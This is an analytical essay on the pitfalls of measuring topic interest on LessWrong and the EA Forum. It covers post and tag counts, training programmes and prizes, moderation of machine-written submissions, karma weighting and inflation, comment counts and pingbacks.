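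Arnold offered a personal impression of the cause. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, a very pessimistic post about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI, and followed it with *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out around the same time as the first post. Arnold thought the posts and models had together persuaded many people that the danger was real, and that these people were working out their reactions in writing. Recruitment projects such as SERI MATS and Refine had also begun to produce full-time alignment researchers.

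Commenters suggested other causes. One blamed the effective altruism movement, which had built large recruitment programmes for AI safety and told newcomers to go to LessWrong for AI. Another said people were posting to get noticed and find a job in alignment. An undergraduate who had posted about AI safety six times in six months, after a single post in the previous four years, attributed this mainly to funding and internships. The year's AI developments had not changed the student's views much.

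A monthly chart can't show which of these explanations is right, because PaLM, DALL-E 2 and the "Death With Dignity" post all appeared within about a week and fall on the same point. One commenter first placed the spike in March, before Yudkowsky's post, then realised they had misread the graph. Even with daily counts, it would be hard to separate the effects of events so close together.

Knowing who wrote the extra posts would be more informative than knowing when they were posted. If most came from established users who had rarely written about AI, Arnold's account of a sudden change of mind would look stronger. If most came from new accounts belonging to people who had just joined a research programme, jobs and funding would look more important. The student's account supports the second explanation, but it comes from only one person.

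The size of the surge is less certain than its existence. A commenter who analysed six months of LessWrong posts found that about 25% were related to AI, below even Arnold's upper bound for 2021. The commenter did not explain how the posts were chosen or classified, so readers can't tell why the figures differ.

Tagging may have affected Arnold's figures too. One user who had hidden the AI tag described looking through the latest posts for AI posts that lacked the tag, adding it, and refreshing the page to make them disappear. Such users had more reason to do this as AI posts became more common, so the share of AI posts that were tagged may have risen too. This could have made the surge look somewhat steeper than it was, but is unlikely to account for most of it.

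### AI's share since 2022

No published chart seems to extend Arnold's monthly figures into 2025 or 2026. As a rough indication, 56% of the 50 posts from June 2025 were about AI, nearly twice the highest share of any core tag in 2021. If those posts were a random sample of the year's posts, the margin of error would be about 14 points, and even the low end, 42%, would be well above 30%. However, the posts came from four consecutive days, so they are not a random sample, and sorting posts by title differs from counting tags.

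The August 2026 index provides a second check. It lists 20,017 AI posts, a little over 40% of everything ever published on LessWrong. If half of all posts date from before 2022 and a quarter of those have the AI tag, then about 60% of the posts since 2022 must have it for the overall share to be 42%. The assumptions are guesses, but the result is close to the share in the June sample and suggests that AI's dominance in 2022 continued after that year.

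Neither calculation gives a figure for 2026 alone. An analyst could get one from the site's dated archive in an afternoon, preferably using several separate weeks. It would be best to avoid unusual months such as November 2025, when participants in a residency that required a post every day wrote 212 of LessWrong's 748 posts.

### Topics on the Effective Altruism Forum

The most detailed published charts of topics over time come from the EA Forum, whose tags are similar to LessWrong's. One user made two studies of the forum. The first, from July 2023, plotted the monthly share of posts carrying each of the ten most common tags, smoothed over six months, from September 2014 to June 2023.

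The study tested a common criticism of effective altruism, that a movement once devoted to global poverty had abandoned it for speculative risks from AI. The charts gave this little support. AI safety had reached a higher share than any topic before it, but its rise began only around the autumn of 2021, and the share for Global Health & Development had slowly increased. The study also found that half of the posts on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, had appeared by an earlier date than half of those on Global Health & Development, the opposite of what one would expect if the critics were right. The user tentatively concluded that the newer concerns had joined the older ones without replacing them.

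An increase in the number of tags per post can inflate topics' shares, and the user listed this among the study's possible confounders. The average post had 1.6 tags in September 2014 and 3.9 by June 2023. If every tag had gained equally from this, a topic on 10% of posts at the start would have been on about 24% by the end, with no change in what people wrote about. A slow increase in the share for global health is therefore compatible with a relative decline. Dividing each post equally among its tags would correct for much of this. The increase in tagging explains the late, steep rise of AI safety less well, because it was spread over nine years.

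Some of the AI trend also comes from a change of label. Use of the "AI risk" tag peaked in mid-2022, and "AI safety" then became the more common tag. A chart of "AI risk" alone would show a decline while posting about AI was growing rapidly.

The second study, *EA EDA* (2024), looked at 2023 in more detail. It used a 21-day rolling mean of each topic's share, so each average covered three of each weekday. At the start of the year, the leading topics were Building effective altruism and Community. The forum was still arguing about the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. AI safety took the lead in March and held it through the end of the year.

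The user attributed this to GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, and to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. That is plausible, but a 21-day trailing average reacts slowly, so the letter's full effect would not have shown until mid-April. If AI safety was already ahead in the first days of March, something else must have caused its lead. The decline in arguments about FTX is an obvious candidate, since a topic can take the lead without rising if the ones above it fall.

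Over the year, Animal Welfare's share of posts rose from 7.9% to 13.9%, and Global Health & Development's from 9.9% to 14.7%. The total number of posts fell, so the number of posts on these topics may not have grown. A 43% drop in the total would have left the number of animal welfare posts unchanged, and a drop of about a third would have done the same for global health. The user also suggested that these topics might have been recovering after the arguments about community and AI had crowded them out, or that December's charitable giving season might have lifted them. One year of data is too little to distinguish a seasonal effect from a trend, but a chart covering several Decembers could be enough.

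The decline in total activity also depends on the starting point. *EA EDA* set both posts and comments to 1.0 in January 2023, at the height of the FTX argument, so an ordinary month looks low by comparison. The scaling confused at least one reader, who wondered how comments could outnumber posts by seven to one when the two lines were so close together. Each line showed change relative to its own starting level, so their heights could not be used to compare the number of posts with the number of comments.

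In a later project, Matt Brooks and colleagues avoided tags by counting words in EA Forum posts and comments from 2024 and 2025. In July 2025, "nematode" was a more popular keyword than "existential risk". Brooks thought that people concerned with animal suffering were becoming more vocal as the movement turned towards AI. A few people writing a lot about soil animals could produce the same result, so a keyword chart should also show the number of distinct authors.

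### Shares within one topic

A study can also measure how discussion within a topic changed. David Harket's *From Paperclips to Bombs* (2025) does this for AI risk on LessWrong, using 884 posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. A text classifier sorted them into abstract risk, such as a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal, and tangible risk, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. The balance moved towards tangible risk after ChatGPT, and a little further after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about both kinds, so the change did not come from the forum splitting into two groups.

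The result is a share of posts about AI risk, so it cannot show whether either kind of post became rarer. If abstract posts had gone from 300 to 320 and tangible ones from 100 to 200, the abstract share would have fallen from 75% to 62% even though the number of abstract posts had risen.

Comparing the two years also makes it hard to separate ChatGPT's effect from earlier changes. AI posts had been multiplying since April 2022, in the middle of the "before" year. If the new writers who arrived that spring were already more interested in tangible risk, the second year's average would have been higher even without ChatGPT. Monthly shares for both years would show whether the balance began to shift in December 2022 or in the spring.

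## Why post counts change when interest does not

The number of posts on a topic can change even when researchers' interest in it does not, partly because people write posts for other reasons. A training programme may expect participants to write one, or a prize may offer half a million dollars for one. Moderators also decide which newcomers' posts go live, and they have become much stricter since 2023. More recently, people have been submitting large numbers of chatbot-written essays to LessWrong.

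### Programmes, prizes and residencies

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme in Berkeley (MATS, formerly SERI MATS) has 372 posts under its tag in LessWrong's index of August 2026. AI Safety Camp, where volunteers form teams around research projects, has 119. The Future Fund Worldview Prize, a 2022 essay contest, has 63, and Apart Research, which runs short research hackathons, has 57. Together these tags cover at most 611 posts, about 3% of the number under the AI tag. These posts can't account for much of the growth in AI posts on the site since 2022, but they can easily distort the chart of a small topic.

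Programme posts often appear close together. Eight of the posts on LessWrong's *MATS Program* tag page went up within 35 hours in July 2022. Two appeared at about 12:10 a.m. Berkeley time on Monday 18 July, and two more a few minutes before midnight that night. Two of the eight have "distillation" (an explanation of somebody else's research) in their titles, and one of those adds "for SERI MATS". It looks very much as if a group of people were finishing an assignment.

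The two posts from late on Monday came from the same author, about a minute apart, and both concerned eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. The tag for that topic has 128 posts, or a little over two per month since the term appeared in late 2021, so these two posts were almost an average month's worth.

A programme can also keep adding posts on a topic for much longer. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break a neural network's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret more easily. At least 17 of the MATS posts from 2024 mention them in the title. The tag for sparse autoencoders has 211 posts, so if all 17 carry it, MATS posts from that one year make up at least 8% of the total.

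Prizes pay people to write about questions the funder chooses. In September 2022 the Future Fund, FTX's charitable arm, offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis changed its beliefs about AI enough. For example, it put the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2043 at 20%, and would pay for an analysis that moved this to 10% or 45%. Entrants could publish on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum under the prize's tag. The fund would post entries published elsewhere, or links to them, on the EA Forum, so the contest also added outside work to that forum's counts.

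The EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* tag page dates the prize's announcement to 23 September. Of the top 15 posts on LessWrong's tag page of the same name, 14 date from 2022, and three of those are numbered parts of one six-part essay. The other is from 2023, after FTX's collapse had ended the contest's funding, so the prize can't have prompted it. LessWrong's tag history also shows that someone added the tag to a post written by other people. The tag is therefore only a rough measure of how many posts the contest produced.

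Readers notice when a contest brings in many posts at once. On its page for another contest, the Cause Exploration Prizes, the EA Forum said that readers who felt in August that there were "way too many submissions" could filter them out.

Tags are little help with the writing residency of November 2025, known as Inkhaven. The index has a tag for "Inkhaven-like posts", but only two posts carry it. Someone who didn't know about the residency might conclude that posting had slumped by February 2026, when a user counted 507 posts, 32% fewer than in November. Without the residents' 212 posts, November's total drops from 748 to 536, or 17.9 a day, and February's 507 come to 18.1 a day. (Some residents would have posted a few times anyway, so the first figure is a little low.)

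Analysts can look for such effects by comparing post dates with programme calendars. MATS runs for ten weeks twice a year, and its summer 2025 programme lasted from 16 June to 22 August. If the number of posts on a topic rises every August and falls every October, it is probably following the cohorts, and comparing one August with another will show the trend better.

A programme's choice of topics is arguably itself evidence of interest, because somebody paid for the programme and experienced researchers decided what they were willing to supervise. MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, and pays its scholars a stipend. If it takes on more mentors in interpretability, the number of interpretability posts will rise because money and expertise are going into that field.

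*MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that 15 mentors supervised 60 scholars that summer. In November 2023 Ryan Kidd, one of the programme's directors, estimated that seven more mentors could take on another 10 to 15 scholars at $21,000 each (*All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*). A donation of about $300,000 could therefore have put a dozen or so new people to work on whatever those seven mentors studied. Their posts would be evidence of what the mentors and the donor cared about, but treating the scholars as a dozen people who had independently picked the same subject would exaggerate the interest in it.

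Programmes also have their own reasons to want posts. MATS links to posts on LessWrong when it describes what its alumni have achieved.

The reply is weaker for prizes and hackathons, because a hackathon entrant may give up only a weekend, while a mentor gives up months. The Future Fund's offer is good evidence of what one funder wanted to know in September 2022, but it is hard to tell how many entrants would have cared about the question without the money.

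### What moderators let through

Before the spring of 2023, LessWrong's moderators often approved a weak first post, perhaps with a downvote, and let readers vote on it. They changed this when many people arrived who wanted to discuss AI but didn't know the site's standards of argument. LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* promised heavier moderation, especially of newcomers. In the comments, a moderator said that AI posts faced a higher standard simply because there were so many of them. Newcomers whose AI posts fell short were advised to read for about 16 hours and think for about four before writing another.

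Soon afterwards the team began to reject more first posts outright and opened the public log of rejections, which LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes. It no longer published weak posts that would previously have stayed up with a low or negative score. A count that includes posts of every score could therefore fall in 2023 even if people were submitting the same things.

The stricter rules also affected some topics more than others. Besides AI, the moderators named acausal extortion (the idea that a future AI might punish people who failed to help create it) and requests for help with depression or mysterious illnesses. One moderator preferred newcomers to wait before posting fiction. If posts on any of these topics became rarer after April 2023, tighter moderation is an obvious explanation to rule out.

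Limits on how often people may post have a similar effect. In the same discussion on LessWrong, a moderator proposed that users should by default publish at most one post a week. The site did adopt automatic limits, which mainly affect people with low karma or heavily downvoted recent posts. In *All of Sarah Cheng's Comments + Replies*, Cheng later announced that the EA Forum had copied them, partly because new users were publishing low-quality AI-generated posts. Someone who would have written five poor posts in a week now adds fewer to the count, even if they are just as interested in the topic.

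An analyst can check for these effects by looking at the rejected posts. LessWrong's *Moderation Log* usually gives a reason for each rejection, such as "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", along with the start of the text. Sorting these posts by topic and adding them to the accepted ones gives an estimate of how many posts people submitted on each topic. The estimate works only from 2023 onwards, and it omits plain spam, which moderators handle separately.

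### Submissions that language models wrote

In July 2025 a LessWrong moderator reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about having discovered an emergent, self-aware process while talking to a chatbot. The posts usually looked machine-written. A colleague's table suggested a lower figure of about eight a day over the previous month, up from an average that had once been below one. The table left out comments, which added another 80 or so that month. The first moderator still had the impression of processing about 30 new users each morning and rejecting probably more than three quarters of them for machine-written text, though this may partly reflect the backlog that built up when the moderators put the job off.

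Even the lower figure comes to about 240 posts a month, nearly half as many as the 507 that the site published in February 2026.

A reader suspected that chatbots were sending people who wrote about conscious AI to LessWrong, and spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such material. All of them included LessWrong among their suggestions. The surge in these submissions may therefore reflect chatbots' advice more than interest among researchers, most of whom were not involved.

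By the spring of 2026, the same moderator saw fewer accounts of awakened chatbots and more reports of plausible-looking experiments, such as switching off parts of a neural network to see what happens. Often the writer had no background in machine learning and had worked with a chatbot for months. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these reports were legitimate. Any that are wrongly accepted will add to the post counts for interpretability, and they are much harder to spot than accounts of awakened chatbots.

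LessWrong's rules changed over the same period. Its 2025 policy barred first-time writers from using any machine-written text. Established users could use a model's help if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words and avoided typical chatbot style. In practice this was close to a ban, and LessWrong later admitted that moderators had enforced it "very inconsistently" on established users.

The March 2026 policy extended automatic rejection to established users and lowered the score at which the software rejects a post. A model's draft counts as machine-written even after a person edits it. A person who writes the text may still have a model edit it lightly or do much of the research. If established users published fewer posts on a topic in April 2026 than in February, the software may have rejected some of their posts, or they may have published them elsewhere.

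Changes in machine-written submissions and moderation can make submitted and accepted posts move in opposite directions. Suppose people write 100 posts on a topic in each of two months, while machine-written submissions grow from 20 to 200. Moderators respond by lowering the threshold at which software flags a post as machine-written, which also catches some human writing. Total submissions rise from 120 to 300, but the number of accepted posts can fall, even though people wrote as many posts as before.

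| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People's own posts submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Machine-written posts submitted | 20 | 200 |
| **All submitted posts** | **120** | **300** |
| People's own posts accepted | 70 | 60 |
| Machine-written posts accepted | 10 | 5 |
| **All accepted posts** | **80** | **65** |

Submissions rise by 150% and accepted posts fall by 19%, although people are writing as much as before. An analyst would see a decline in the accepted posts alone, but a boom after adding the rejected ones. It would be better to estimate the second row by running a machine-text detector on both accepted and rejected posts. The detector would still make mistakes, but using the same threshold in both months would keep its standard constant.

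Recent post counts on the EA Forum are hard to compare with LessWrong's because the two sites handle machine-written posts differently. Under a policy published in July (EA Forum, 2026), the EA Forum uses software to label posts by how likely they are to be machine-written, instead of rejecting them. The same wave of submissions could therefore raise a topic's count on the EA Forum but not on LessWrong.

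### Comparing the checks

Counting distinct authors instead of posts, leaving out programme posts, and setting a minimum karma may reduce these distortions. The table applies the author count and the karma minimum to the MATS posts from July 2022 and the 15 prize posts.

| | Posts | Distinct authors | Posts with at least 30 karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 17–19 July 2022 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Future Fund prize | 15 | 13 | 5 |

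Counting distinct authors instead of posts barely reduces the bursts caused by programmes and prizes, because these attract many people who each write one or two posts. It is equally ineffective against machine-written submissions, most of which come from new accounts. It works well for a residency, where a small group writes many posts, and for essays published in six parts. But it would also hide a real increase in work by the same few researchers, which is how a small technical topic might well grow.

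**Leaving out programme posts** removes both bursts, but also any posts that their authors would have written anyway. The prize posts include Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which plenty of people evidently wanted to read, as it has 385 karma. The check also removes a larger share of posts as programmes grow. If half of a topic's new researchers enter through MATS one year and three quarters do the next, the number of remaining posts can fall while the topic expands. The check also depends on programme tags, which are missing from nearly all of the Inkhaven posts.

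A **minimum karma** of 30 removes most of the posts in both groups, and probably nearly all of the worst machine-written ones. It also removes serious work by beginners, which matters when measuring whether a topic is attracting new people. A high minimum also favours posts that are popular for other reasons. The top 50 LessWrong posts of December 2025 all have at least 92 karma, and four of them are fundraising appeals.

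Posts with high karma can also contain text written by a language model. One of those 50 posts is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, with 131 karma. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who co-wrote it, listed it among several posts for which he had substantial help from a language model. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose, and edits the result. The moderators were happy with these posts, and their detector scored them all zero.

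A stricter check is to count only authors who first posted on the site at least a year earlier. This excludes most programme cohorts, prize entrants and people referred by chatbots. But it also excludes new researchers, who account for much of a field's growth, so a young topic could double in size without the count rising until a year after the newcomers' first posts.

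## Karma, comments and links between posts as measures of interest

Post counts leave out people who read about a topic but don't write about it. Readers also show interest when they vote, comment, link to a post from their own writing, or take part in LessWrong's yearly vote on its best posts. These signals measure different things, and the rules for several of them have changed over the years.

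### How votes become karma

A LessWrong reader gives an ordinary vote with a click and a strong vote by holding the button down. A post's karma is the total weight of its upvotes minus the total weight of its downvotes, and the weight of each vote depends on how much karma the voter has earned. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* gives the full scale, which includes these steps:

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
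|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The same score can therefore come from very different numbers of people. A post would get 60 points from the ordinary votes of 60 newcomers or of 30 users with 1,000 karma each, or from the strong votes of five users with 75,000 karma each. An analyst can tell these cases apart by dividing the post's karma by its number of votes, which gives 1, 2 and 12 points per vote. The number of votes alone doesn't measure approval, because it counts both upvotes and downvotes.

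Established users seem to use strong votes sparingly. One user reported almost never casting them, and judged from the site's scores that the same was true of other veterans. Another disliked having a powerful vote because people could guess who had used it. So veterans probably have less influence over scores than the table suggests.

Karma also includes the author's own vote. When LessWrong tested strong votes in 2018, each new comment began with a strong upvote from its author, and one user complained that a typical comment's score mostly reflected who had written it. *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) reduced the automatic vote to an ordinary one for comments but kept the strong vote for posts. Under that rule, a newcomer's post starts at 1 point and a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts at 10. If users with high karma write most of the posts on a small technical topic, much of the topic's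 median karma could come from the authors' own votes.

*Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (roughly, "weighted voting must be destroyed") argues that weighted voting gives well-known writers too much prominence on the front page and in the comments. Defenders reply that on most of the internet, votes are hard to interpret because they come mostly from whichever new users turn up when something becomes popular. For measuring interest, the weights matter most when two topics have different readers. If 50 newcomers upvote a post on one topic and 50 veterans upvote a post on another, the second post gets twice the karma from ordinary votes alone.

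Readers also vote differently. Some upvote anything they like, while others upvote a post only if its score is lower than they think it deserves. A LessWrong developer defended the second practice in 2018, arguing that if everyone voted their own opinion, a comment's score would mostly reflect how many people had seen it. But someone measuring interest may want that number. If 200 readers like a post and most of them won't upvote it once its score reaches 80, the score will understate the post's popularity, and this effect will be largest for the best-liked posts.

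### Correcting for inflation

Karma scores from different years are not directly comparable, because LessWrong has made votes heavier and the number of voters has changed. Ordinary votes were worth up to 3 points in the 2018 test version and have been worth at most 2 since February 2020. The developers originally planned to apply the new weights to old votes too, but had not done so as of 2020.

The EA Forum, which made a similar change in late 2018, has the clearest published attempt at a correction. In 2021 a user downloaded about 5,000 posts, close to the whole forum at the time, and found that the average karma of a month's posts had risen steadily since 2014 before levelling off in the last two years or so. The user then divided each post's karma by the average for the month in which it appeared:

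**adjusted karma = post's karma ÷ mean karma of that month's posts**

A post with 60 karma in a month when posts averaged 20 gets an adjusted score of 3. A later post with 90 karma in a month when posts averaged 45 gets 2, so the older post ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

On this measure, the best-received post on the EA Forum up to March 2021 was from 2014, and three posts from 2015 ranked 11th to 13th. Most of the top 15 were from 2020 and 2021, even though average karma had stopped rising by then. The user concluded that the growing forum was producing a larger number of both outstanding and forgettable posts.

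If that is right, scores had become more spread out, and dividing by the mean doesn't correct for spread. One commenter suggested measuring how many standard deviations each post was above its month's mean. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically are from the mean. Using it instead of dividing by the mean can reverse a ranking. If the month averaging 20 had a standard deviation of 20 and the month averaging 45 had one of 15, the post with 60 karma would be 2 standard deviations above its mean and the post with 90 would be 3 above, so the newer post would rank higher.

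A more serious objection is that old posts keep collecting votes, and the late votes carry the new weights. The second-ranked post from 2015 had about 10 karma for most of its life, as its author remembered it, but had since climbed to 59, probably because other posts kept linking to it. A commenter on another inflation-adjusted ranking of EA Forum posts cited the first-place post, from 2014, which had 70 karma from 69 votes in 2019 and later had 179 from 125. The 56 additional votes added 109 points, or nearly two each, compared with about one each for the earlier votes. Dividing by the 2014 average treats all 179 points as if readers had given them under the 2014 rules.

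LessWrong posts also keep gaining karma after their first weeks, and some gain much more than others. *Simulators*, a 2022 post arguing that a language model is best understood as something that simulates the writers of text, gained 17%, from 612 karma in an early count to 719 by June 2026. Over the same period, *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* gained 28% and *The shard theory of human values* 12%. An analyst can account for this by comparing posts at the same age, for example 30 days after publication, but that requires either recording karma from now on or finding enough archived copies of old pages.

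The correction has another weakness when the topic under study makes up a large part of the site. Suppose 60% of posts are about AI, and their mean karma rises from 30 to 45 while the mean for all other posts stays at 20.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean karma, AI posts | 30 | 45 | +50% |
| Mean karma, other posts | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Mean karma, all posts | 26 | 35 | +35% |
| Adjusted karma, AI posts | 1.15 | 1.29 | +11% |
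| Adjusted karma, other posts | 0.77 | 0.57 | −26% |

When karma is divided by the average for all posts, an increase for AI posts looks smaller than it is because those posts also raise the average. A 50% increase appears as 11%, and other posts seem to lose popularity even though readers voted on them as before. Dividing by the average for posts that are not about AI would show the full 50%. The problem is negligible for a topic with 2% of posts, such as corrigibility in a busy year.

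### Visibility and votes

Karma affects which posts readers see, and therefore which ones they can vote on. The main list on LessWrong's front page ranks posts by karma and steadily discounts them with age. A post that gets a few early votes stays near the top for longer, so more people see it and some of them vote for it, and small early differences in karma can grow into large ones.

Since January 2023, the site has also ranked posts with the Rationality or World Modeling tag as if they had 10 more karma. *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* explains that this applies only to readers who have not chosen their own settings, and that it does not change the karma readers see. A rationality post with 10 karma ranks level with an AI post of the same age with 20, while one with 300 ranks level with an AI post with 310. The boost therefore helps most when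 a post is new and has few votes, which is also when extra visibility can do the most for its eventual score.

It is less clear whether AI posts also get a penalty. In a list of ways to collect karma, one frequent contributor advised against mentioning AI, saying that the front page penalises the AI tag by default. The team's 2022 post *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* mentioned de-emphasising AI as an alternative to promoting other subjects. But *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, which later described the default settings, listed only the two boosts. The contributor may have been thinking of these, since promoting two topics pushes every other topic down. Either way, if rationality posts gained karma relative to AI posts in early 2023, the new ranking is an obvious possible cause.

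*Take the wheel, Shoggoth!* (Ruby, 2024) announced a larger change on 23 April 2024, the first site-wide test of a recommendation system that chooses posts for each reader. In the earliest results, people who got the recommendations clicked 20 to 30% more often than a control group, but mainly because the system was showing them posts with titles like "If you weren't such an idiot...". In response, the team required half of the recommended posts to be more than a year old and another 30% to be between 30 days and a year old.

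The team then changed the default list for logged-in users, giving half the places to the ordinary ranking and half to recommendations. Posts more than 30 days old therefore fill at least 40% of the list, which leaves fewer places for new posts. The team also noticed that readers vote much less on old posts, although it wasn't sure that they value those posts less. Both effects could lower the total number of votes, so a fall in a topic's average karma after the spring of 2024 may have nothing to do with the topic.

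Ideally, an analyst would divide a post's votes by its number of readers. If 40 of 200 readers upvote one post and 80 of 1,600 upvote another, the first has half the karma but four times the approval rate. But the forums do not publish view counts. Someone with access to them argued against publishing them, saying that views are a poor guide to quality and that authors would start writing to increase them.

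The posts that attract the most readers are often the easiest to read. The contributor who gave advice on collecting karma had recently spent about a month on two posts about social status, which scored 71 and 36. Three others, each written in a few hours, scored 57, 60 and 121. The contributor thought that a month's work tends to produce a lot of technical detail, while a few hours produce stories, rants and speculation, which are more fun to read. This is only one writer's experience, but the EA Forum's staff similarly said that posts that appeal to several groups of readers get more karma than specialised ones, stay on the front page longer, and so get even more karma.

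Average karma is a poor way to compare an accessible topic, such as AI timelines, with a technical one, such as agent foundations. Comparing a topic's average karma with its own past average is safer, as long as the ranking rules and the mix of introductory and technical posts have not changed much.

### What draws comments

Posts that readers like equally can get very different numbers of comments. LessWrong lists these four posts from 2022, all with 137 karma:

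| Post | Comments |
|---|---|
| *Beyond Blame Minimization* | 47 |
| *LessWrong Now Has Dark Mode* | 31 |
| *Announcing the LessWrong Curated Podcast* | 27 |
| *AI-Written Critiques Help Humans Notice Flaws* | 5 |

The last post links to OpenAI alignment research on using models to point out mistakes that human judges might miss. It drew a sixth as many comments as the announcement of a darker colour scheme. Any user can have an opinion on the site's colours, but a useful comment on a research paper requires reading it and knowing something about the subject.

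Disagreement also draws comments. Among 2022 posts with slightly higher karma, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* has 62 comments on LessWrong and *Limits to Legibility* has 11. The first takes up a long-running argument about whether AI systems will improve themselves. Someone who disagrees with a post often wants to explain why, and may get a reply, while someone who agrees can just upvote it.

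Disagreement can also lower a post's karma, because downvotes cancel upvotes, while raising its comment count. A post with 90 points of upvotes and 60 of downvotes has the same karma as a post with 30 points of upvotes and no downvotes, although far more people cared enough to vote on the first.

The EA Forum user who corrected karma for inflation also tried to measure controversy directly, with a formula borrowed from Reddit:

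**controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^(smaller number ÷ larger number)**

A post with 30 upvotes and 30 downvotes has an exponent of 1 and a score of 60, while one with 50 upvotes and 10 downvotes has an exponent of 0.2 and a score of about 2.3. The average score rose sharply at several points in 2016 and 2018 and then declined. Many of the most controversial posts criticised organisations, community norms or individual people, although the user had expected party politics to be the most divisive subject.

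A commenter pointed out that the formula gives a post with 50 upvotes and one downvote a score of 1.08, while a special rule gives a post with no downvotes a score of 0. The monthly average therefore depends heavily on how many posts received at least one downvote, which could change because more people were voting. Still, the list of controversial posts is useful for spotting when comment counts may be a misleading measure of interest in a topic. If comments on AI governance double in a year when people are arguing about a particular company's conduct, readers may be more interested in the argument than in governance.

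For alignment, comments and interest may have moved in opposite directions. In 2018 a longtime LessWrong user remembered when the site had hundreds of comments a day, and found it strange that alignment posts now got so few compared with that period's posts on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose between actions). The user reasoned that far more people must be working on alignment in 2018 than had ever been interested in decision theory.

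The user gave no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown, but it has several plausible causes. A puzzle in decision theory often takes a paragraph to state, and any reader can propose a solution, whereas much alignment research builds on earlier technical work. People who work on alignment professionally can also discuss it with colleagues instead of on the site. A member of the LessWrong team replied that users' habits had changed a good deal.

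The same team member noted that the median number of comments per post had risen a little since the site's 2017 relaunch, while the mean had probably stayed about the same. The mean was no higher mostly because Scott Alexander, whose posts drew very long comment threads, had moved to his own blog. A comparison of comments on alignment and decision theory should therefore use medians and check how much of the older discussion took place under posts by a few famous writers.

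### Links from later posts

Votes and comments mostly arrive soon after a post appears. Pingbacks, the links from later posts, take longer because someone has to write another post first. They are also stronger evidence of interest, since linking to a post usually means the writer found it worth using or answering.

A member of the LessWrong team extracted the pingbacks for posts from 2022 and published them as *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*, with an accompanying spreadsheet. The counts may include links from comments as well as posts. These are some of the entries:

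| Post | Karma | Pingbacks | From other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* | 870 | 159 | 157 |
| *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* | 862 | 28 | 28 |
| *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* | 647 | 17 | 17 |
| *Simulators* | 612 | 128 | 123 |
| *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn* | 273 | 97 | 90 |
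| *How likely is deceptive alignment?* | 101 | 48 | 35 |
| *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* | 79 | 37 | 9 |
| *Notes on Resolve* | 9 | 28 | 0 |

The first two posts have almost the same karma, but *AGI Ruin* has nearly six times as many pingbacks. It is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, and *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is a reply to it by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Later writers who wanted to mention the pessimistic case usually linked to Yudkowsky's post.

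The table's last two posts show how much authors can raise their pingback counts by linking to their own work. *Notes on Resolve* is part of a series whose posts link to one another, and all 28 of its pingbacks come from its own author. One commenter joked that their own posts would vanish from the list without such links. The list's compiler was less concerned, arguing that if someone's follow-up posts earn a lot of karma, that counts in favour of the post they build on. It is still better to leave out self-links when measuring how many people are interested in a topic, because a 15-part series by one researcher, though possibly valuable, shows only one person's interest.

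The spreadsheet also adds up the karma of the posts that link to each post. On this measure *Simulators* and the "sharp left turn" post are almost level, at 7,723 and 7,728. (The latter argues that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not.) *Simulators* has more than twice the karma of the "sharp left turn" post and about a third more pingbacks, but the posts linking to it average 60 karma, compared with 80 for those linking to the other post. Which was more influential depends on whether a link from a popular post should count for more. Weighting links by karma also brings in karma's problems, including inflation and the advantage of posts that are easy to read.

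A commenter suggested computing a version of PageRank, the method behind Google's original search results, which gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that receives many valuable links. This would reduce the influence of karma, though a closely connected group of authors could still raise one another's scores.

A link doesn't always indicate agreement, because critics also have good reason to link to the posts they are answering. *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*, for example, criticises shard theory, a proposal about how training gives people and AI systems their values. Links from critics should count in a measure of attention, but to find out whether researchers are adopting an approach, someone has to read at least a sample of the linking posts.

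The number of pingbacks a post receives also depends on how many posts are published after it. LessWrong published 6,264 posts in 2023 and 4,826 in 2024, a fall of 23%, so a post from late 2023 had fewer posts that could link to it in its first year than a post from late 2022. To compare the two, an analyst could count the links each post received in its first two years, for example, and divide by the number of posts published in that period.

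### The Annual Review

LessWrong's Annual Review is an even slower measure. Each winter, users vote on which posts from an earlier year have held up best. According to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a post needs two positive votes and then at least one written review to reach the final vote. In that vote, each extra point of support for a post uses up more of the voter's allowance than the last, which encourages people to spread their votes over several posts.

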